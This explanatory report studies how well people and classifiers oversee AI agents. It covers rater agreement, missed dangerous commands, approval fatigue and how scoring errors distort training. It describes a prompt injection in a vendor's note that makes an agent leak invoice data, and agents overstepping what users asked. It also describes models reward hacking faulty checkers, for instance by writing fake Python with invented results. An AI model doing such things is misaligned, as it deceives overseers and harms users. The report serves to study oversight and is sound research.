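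Readers can overestimate how consistently individuals score if they overlook that a published coefficient describes the average of several raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for the average of nine people who rated AI answers. The equivalent for a single rater is about 0.965, so the distinction hardly matters here. It matters much more when coefficients are lower, since the average of nine raters can have an ICC of 0.8 when the figure for a single rater is only about 0.31.

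A reliability of 0.8 means that a second group drawn from the same population would give about the same average, though both groups could be wrong in the same way.

### Where experts agree

Experts can agree well even when judging how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six experienced clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of risk. Three clinicians judged each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot had noticed the risk and whether it had directed the user to human help. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

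All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of the 450 judgements, and any two of them matched about 83% of the time. But in the most common type of disagreement, which made up 27.5% of the mismatched pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

Several differences could explain why this group rated so much more consistently than the psychiatrists. The clinicians filled in a 30-item form, which included whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety, and their answers determined the ratings. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The conversations also ranged from good to dangerous, which gave the raters larger real differences to agree on. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so they may have shared a way of judging conversations that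 outside clinicians would not.

Results from an earlier version of the same test suggest that the form and training mattered. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), pairs of clinicians matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. Both the rating guide and the procedure changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change helped most.

How much experts agree can depend on which aspect of an answer they are judging. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI-written proofs of research-level problems. On the 18 questions with several graders, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty and 68.9% on whether the proof showed insight. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers of a public information service agreed much more on whether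 an answer had the right scope (AC1 of 0.83) than on whether it was fit to publish (0.29), though few answers had more than one reviewer.

Supervisors of a refund agent would probably agree almost perfectly on whether the agent checked the order before paying, and much less on whether it should have asked for a receipt.

### Asking the same person again

None of the psychiatrists scored a reply twice, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure how stable each person's scores were. This gap matters because people who score the same reply differently each time will also disagree with each other.

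*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small, direct test of consistency. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

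If a person has a settled preference for every pair but reports the wrong one with probability e, independently each time, their two reports on a pair match when both are right or both are wrong. This has probability (1 - e)² + e², so an error rate of 20% gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, or 68% agreement. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, so this level of agreement between different people would not be evidence that their values differ.

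People repeat some parts of a judgement more consistently than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. By analogy, a supervisor might reliably notice that something is wrong with a refund but score it differently each time.

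Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such instability in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026) contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. They compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs.

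The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. It is about 55% in a robustness check in the same paper that used many more pairs. More than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower figure involved different replies to the same prompt, which a person may have good reason to score differently. The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply from the same model twice. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so they show how much a score can change but not how often this happens.

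PluriHarms also compared three pairs of requests that its researchers judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average across all raters also fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding more raters would not have removed that effect, because the wording changed the group's average and not just individual scores.

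Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affect the majority label, harmful or not. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of that person's scores on the theme by the variance in random selections of that person's scores. People with a high ratio counted as inconsistent. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and they report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

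This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. A careful person who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 can get a high ratio because they tell the two apart. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the detailed results from simulated panels of five, the majority flipped for 17 prompts when the panels used only the consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. The 18.6% may combine both counts, in which case removing inconsistent raters would account for about 11%.

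### Missing a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when somebody changes their choice. Each of 50 online participants picked the better answer from each of 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, 200 times in all, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

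Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written reasons suggest that the other 91% of choices were not meaningless. In 69 cases, people who had not reported the swap gave reasons that matched the answer they had actually chosen. In 42 cases the reasons matched the substituted answer, and in 71 they were too vague to match either one. Counting later questionnaires as well, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap.

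The page also made swaps hard to catch because it showed one answer without its label or the alternative. Ordinary training data would keep the original choice, and the experiment does not show whether people would make the same choice again. Wu, who separately trained models on deliberately corrupted labels, lists test-retest studies as future work. The experiment does show that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they did not make, so a written reason is weak evidence that a judgement was firm.

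### Noise, unstable opinions or principled differences

Standard practice is to treat disagreement as noise around a shared view and average it away. Griffith and colleagues' Advise rests on the same assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues object that some people have no opinion to report, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Jafari and colleagues argue that experts may disagree because they hold different and defensible ideas of good practice.

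These explanations predict different results when researchers repeat or vary the measurement:

| Test | Noise around a shared view | Unstable opinions | Principled differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person scores the case again | Mostly similar scores | Often very different scores | Similar scores |
| Someone rewords the case | Little change | Scores follow the wording | Little change |
| Two raters score many cases | Differences cancel out | Differences depend on the context | One is stricter on the same points every time |
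| The retailer adds raters | The average approaches the shared view | The average depends on how the question was put | The average is a compromise that few people hold |

There is good evidence that people score inconsistently when a right answer exists. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two mathematics teachers marked 150 pieces of pupils' work and agreed on about 76%. A third teacher settled nearly all of the roughly 36 disagreements, and only 10 to 20 pieces were open to reasonable dispute. How carefully people read also seems to matter. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of AI answers before choosing between them. People who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers.

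The psychiatrists seem to have applied different standards when scoring clarity about AI limits, since random slips would not lead someone to give 92% of replies a 2. In an interview afterwards, Rater C said that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

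Later interviews are imperfect evidence, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they had not made. The explanation here is more convincing because it also fits hundreds of scores. The pattern is less clear for the two factors about harm, because the paper is inconsistent about which end of those scales means danger.

Even on AI limits, the psychiatrists may have disagreed mainly about what the question meant. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people who interpret a word like "helpful" differently can each be consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. Bentley and colleagues' rating guide settles this point by lowering a chatbot's score if it doesn't remind the user that it is an AI. Clinicians who follow the guide can agree on the score and still disagree about whether the reminder should be required. Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that longer training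 would help, since it might make people score alike without changing their minds.

Opinions can be partly stable and partly unstable. *PluriHarms* found that models fitted to individual raters predicted those raters' scores better than a model of the consensus did, which would not happen if people answered at random. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues found large swings in the same data. A person can be generally stricter than average and still give the same request 40 today and 70 next week.

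None of the three main studies included all the tests needed to separate the explanations. Jafari and colleagues had the same people score every case and then interviewed them, but did not repeat any cases. Ghafouri and colleagues included repeated and reworded cases but no interviews, and they sorted the 44 changed scores into types by their own judgement. They attributed 25 to the scorer having no opinion, largely because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about a greeting. Wu tested whether people noticed a substitution. In a stronger study, the same experts would write down their standards and then score the same cases weeks apart, in two wordings.

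For refunds, some of the disagreement will also be about how many claims are false. The retailer can ask each supervisor for an estimate as well as a score, and compare the estimates with its fraud records. If the two supervisors still disagree after accepting the same fraud rate, they probably differ over how much money the retailer should risk to keep an honest customer happy. Averaging their scores would then set the retailer's policy halfway between their views, even though nobody had decided on that policy.

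## What supervisors miss when they approve agent actions

The psychiatrists and clinicians had time to read what they scored, but a supervisor who approves an agent's actions while doing other work may give each one only a few seconds. The score is also cruder, since the usual options are approve and refuse. And the prompt appears just when the supervisor wants the agent to carry on.

An approval is useful evidence only if the supervisor would have refused a bad action. In ordinary use, nobody knows how many bad actions supervisors approve, so researchers have to insert some themselves and count how many of them supervisors refuse.

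### 1,053 dangerous commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has traditionally asked its users to approve commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone does not prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of commands if only 2 in 1,000 were dangerous.

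The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, tested on the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%.

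Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier used at the time wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the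 company's own staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, so the 89% score may be optimistic for everyday mistakes.

Even with these reservations, the testers' detection rate is very low. If 0.2% of commands are dangerous, then 200 of every 100,000 are. At the testers' detection rate and the 97% approval rate, people would approve 97,000 commands, including about 173 of the dangerous ones. Review would therefore lower the share of dangerous commands only from 0.2% to 0.18%. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people, but an approval of this kind is barely evidence that a command is safe. A refusal is better evidence that a command is dangerous, since about 27 of the 3,000 refused commands, or 0.9%, would be.

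### Habit, hurry and the fiftieth prompt

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because almost all the earlier ones were harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

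*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A prompt about a routine action uses up attention the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one, so asking for approval more often can make the whole system less safe.

Many people also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, users did this because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

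Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit or a deadline rather than growing trust. If a product stops asking after ten approvals in a row, it could easily be counting habit or time pressure as trust.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write seem about as likely as others to approve the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference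 that could easily be chance.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed this adjustment because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The data are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general.

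*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that asking supervisors less often does not solve the problem, so fatigue is not the only cause. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

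The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody, but these people clearly had some reason other than fatigue for approving.

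### What the prompt leaves out

Even an alert supervisor will approve a bad action if the approval request contains no sign of the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary. Only the earlier steps reveal that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

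The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
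| The same facts, with their combined effect summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary in the last row (for example, that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows) may have helped further. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The summary made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with or without it.

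With the better prompts, reviewers took about twice as long as with the short description and refused more safe requests. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more suspicious than a supervisor who sees one unsafe request in 500.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that approval prompts for single commands, the most common kind in commercial products, also carry the least information. In 31 of the reports about damaged or misused files, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

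Suppose an agent asks a supervisor to approve a refund for a broken kettle. If the prompt reads "Refund this customer?" and shows the price and a photograph, the refund would look fine to most supervisors. It would look more questionable if the prompt also showed that the customer had sent no receipt and had reported three other broken kettles that year.

### Work that looks right

More information can also mislead, because much of it comes from the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find a child's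 ticket price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

In the second study, people used different summaries to judge the agent's finished answers. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The plan could be sensible even though the agent had carried out one step badly.

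For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the requirements with links to the evidence for each, and compared it with a more ordinary record of the agent's steps. With the new interface, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Participants' overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect this was because of the green check marks beside the requirements, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete.

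One remedy is to withhold the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which would also help with foresight scores. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the developers also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on their test of overstepping. A human supervisor could similarly judge the action before reading the explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

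### Confident and wrong

Supervisors who miss an error usually don't feel that they missed anything. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions.

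Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for faulty solutions as for corrected ones, so it was a poor indicator of whether participants had fixed the fault.

In 65 of the 71 cases, supervisors made at least one check beyond the required tests, but in 23 of those the check was general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases supervisors produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

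*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a similar shortcut, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A retailer taking the same shortcut would assume that a refund is justified because the order number matches.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

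Time was a better indicator than confidence of whether people had caught the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went on repairing the code. Still, a retailer that wants to know whether its supervisors are really reviewing refunds would learn more from how long they take than from how certain they say they are.

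### When a review pays for itself

If supervisors catch so little, a review may cost more than it saves. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the reviewer's detection rate and c the cost of one review. The review is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

If 0.2% of an agent's actions are harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, the expected loss is $20 per action. A reviewer prevents a fraction d of that loss.

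| Reviewer | Detection rate | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|
| Person early in a session | 17% | $3.40 |
| Person after 50 prompts | 5% | $1.00 |
| Automated classifier | 89% | $17.80 |

If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and a proper review takes two minutes, the review costs $2. The break-even detection rate is 2 / 20, or 10%, so the review is worth doing early in the session but not after 50 prompts.

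Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If they wrongly refuse 1% of them, and each mistake costs $50 in delay and annoyance, this adds about 50 cents to the average cost of a review. The early review is still worth 90 cents more than it costs.

The rule treats each review separately, but they all draw on the same person's attention. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person reviewing 100 such actions catches 17% of the harmful ones during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Ignoring false refusals, reviewing all 100 prevents $220 of expected losses and costs $200, for a gain of $20. Reviewing only 50 prevents $170 and costs $100, for a gain of $70. If the retailer can pick out the 50 riskiest actions to review, and these account for 80% of the expected loss, the gain rises to $172.

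The refund claim follows the same rule. Under the agent's original policy, its decisions are worth 2 points on average and the best action is worth 6, so it loses 4 points per claim. A supervisor who caught and corrected 17% of its mistakes, regardless of size, would add 0.68 points per claim. After one round of training, the average rises to about 3.3, and the same supervisor would add only about 0.46. As an agent improves, each review adds less value, and supervisors who rarely see mistakes may also become worse at noticing them.

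The value of human review is hard to estimate. A retailer can measure how often supervisors catch bad actions by planting known ones among the approval prompts, but it can only guess how often a new agent will make serious mistakes. The largest losses may never have happened before, and if the guess is ten times too low, review will look ten times less useful than it is.

### Choosing what to review

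Many systems decide how closely to review an action by what it could damage and whether it can be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that simple browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible steps, such as writing a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin.

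Being able to undo a mistake reduces the loss L. If the retailer could recover 90% of a $10,000 mistake, the review worth $3.40 would be worth 34 cents, and the supervisor could spend the time on something else. Holding refunds for a day would have this effect if somebody used the day to look for false claims. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action, because prompts currently tend to treat all actions of one type as equally risky.

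People want to check for misunderstandings as well as danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. They were more likely to step in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). A system that asks for approval only before dangerous actions would miss many of the mistakes that users correct.

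**Automated screening** uses software to select which actions a person reviews. As Anthropic first described its system, Claude Code can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project, since developers can inspect and reverse those changes. A fast filter checks all other actions, and a slower model rechecks those it flags. After refusing three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user.

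In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not give permission to overwrite its history. Human reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky, so a screening tool has no settled standard to match.

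When a good screening tool already checks actions, a second check by a person adds little for most of them. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. With the same $20 expected loss per action, having a person check everything the classifier allows would prevent about 11 cents of loss per action. If the possible loss were $1 million instead of $10,000, it would prevent about $11. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. However, the testers answered ordinary prompts all session, and someone who saw only a few selected cases might do better.

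**Reviewing plans instead of steps** replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People probably read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and someone may reject it over taste. The figures therefore do not show that plan review catches 13 times as many dangerous actions.

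A plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a good plan before the agent read the vendor's note. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions in batches, which lets the supervisor see what the agent actually did, but only afterward. This suits changes that people can undo, but something still has to check an irreversible action just before it runs.

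Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files and data went into each new file and compares a proposed action with the user's original instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of test runs with an unsafe result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

A supervisor could approve a general plan for refunds, such as asking for a receipt whenever a claim lacks proof. Software could check that each payment follows the plan, and a person could review unusual claims as well as the large ones that Amazon's refund limits already catch.

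### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The current text of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

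The duty does not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that delayed parts of the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act was due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides on loans probably would.

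Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The 2026 studies give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much, since the developers who knew about problems with agents were, if anything, less careful about approvals. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The broader requirement of effective oversight may matter more, because it explicitly includes interface tools and so could cover what a prompt shows. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so it does not settle whether a supervisor who stops 5% of dangerous actions is overseeing the system effectively.

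For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each caught 17% of errors independently, together they would catch 1 - 0.83², or about 31%. They would catch fewer if both were tired or had read the same misleading summary.

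## How scoring errors change what the AI learns

When a supervisor approves a bad action, that action goes through. If the company also trains the agent on approvals, the mistake affects later decisions too. The damage depends less on how often supervisors are wrong than on whether the agent can learn to cause their mistakes.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Count an approval as a score of 1 and a refusal as 0. Let u be the share of bad actions that the supervisor wrongly approves, and w the share of good actions that they wrongly refuse. If nothing except the quality of the action affects the chance of a mistake, then

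average score of a good action = 1 - w

average score of a bad action = u

Training compares each score with the agent's average, so only the gap between these two numbers shows the agent which action is better:

J = (1 - w) - u = 1 - wrongful approvals - wrongful refusals

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one who approves good and bad actions at the same rate.

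Anthropic's testers approved 86% of bad actions, and Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of requests. A supervisor who approved bad actions and refused good ones at those rates would have a J of 1 - 0.86 - 0.03 = 0.11.

Suppose this supervisor reviews the refund agent, and only asking for a receipt counts as good. With perfect approvals and a step size of 0.5, COACH's rule would raise the agent's preference for asking by 0.105 on average. With this supervisor, the preference rises by about 0.012, so the agent needs about nine times as many claims to learn the same amount. Chance also has more influence on what the agent learns, because the supervisor approves 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones. It takes about 50 scores of good actions and 50 of bad ones for that gap to be twice its typical random error.

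Some training methods recover part of the lost signal. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. This supervisor approves nearly everything, so the spread is small, and dividing by it makes the remaining signal larger. If half the answers are bad, the signal is about a fifth of what a perfect supervisor would give, compared with a ninth without the division.

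Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how scoring errors affect a whole training run. When J is above 0, bad answers become rarer, and errors only affect how long this takes. At exactly 0, the model drifts without improving, and below 0, bad answers become more common until they dominate. They found the same change of direction at J = 0 when they added random errors to the marking of Python programs.

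J is only 0.11. If the supervisor began refusing more than 14% of good actions, perhaps by rejecting anything unfamiliar, J would fall below 0 and training would make the agent worse.

### Random and exploitable errors in a refund decision

Suppose several supervisors score the kettle claim. Each is right on average, but their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 4. Asking for a receipt is worth 4 points more than refunding now. If a supervisor scores each action once, and the errors follow a bell curve, the refund gets the higher score about 24% of the time. Averaging 16 independent scores for each action reduces the standard deviation to 4/√16 = 1, and the refund then gets the higher average only about 0.2% of the time.

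Suppose instead that every supervisor overrates "refund now" by 6 points, because they picture the grateful customer and forget the false claims that easy refunds attract. Refunding gets an 8, asking a 6 and refusing a -4. The average score for refunding is still 8, whether it is taken over 16 scores or 16,000. The table shows what happens if the agent trains on these scores, starting from its original probabilities with a step size of 0.5.

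| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refunding now | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Probability of asking for a receipt | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average score from supervisors | 5.0 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 8 |
| True average value | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2 |

The first round helps somewhat because the agent refuses fewer claims. After that, refunds replace requests for receipts, and the agent ends up at a value of 2 when it could have reached 6. The supervisors' scores rise throughout, so a retailer that watched only those scores would think training was going well.

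An error of the same size elsewhere might do no lasting harm. Overrating refusals by 6 points would raise their score from -4 to 2, still below the 6 for asking. Overrating refunds by 3 points would slow the agent down but leave asking for a receipt with the highest score. The average size of supervisors' errors is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will end up learning.

The supervisors' habit is an exploitable error because the agent decides whether to refund. Supervisors who are generous on Fridays may be wrong by just as much, but the agent cannot choose when customers write in, so the extra points go to whatever it does that day and, on average, don't favor any one action.

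### Evidence from automatic checkers

Most experiments on this question use software for scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each of a model's answers right or wrong, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running tests on code. These checkers make mistakes too. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes and concluded that the structure of the mistakes matters more than how often they occur.

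Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although its J of 0.4 predicted only slower learning.

Because training time is always limited in practice, random errors can also lower the final result. In the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with correct marking. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful refusals and 14.6 when most were wrongful approvals, so wrongful approvals did somewhat more damage even when random.

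Scoring errors do much more damage when the model can trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with long decimals and built faults into the checker. One version of the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, even if the sum was wrong.

When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. Once nearly every answer earned full marks, the scores no longer distinguished good arithmetic from bad. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result.

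The two words came with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase went with bad answers and to a plateau if it went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers mostly disappeared before they could do any harm.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the model would learn. One faulty checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model's accuracy stalled. Another accepted near misses in only one direction and made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

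Wrongful refusals were less harmful than wrongful approvals, which give the agent a reason to repeat the wrong action. An agent that is wrongly refused has a reason to find another way of doing the right thing. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, for example, one model switched to Chinese and eventually learned the arithmetic. Similarly, a refund supervisor who refuses every curt request for a receipt would teach the agent to ask politely.

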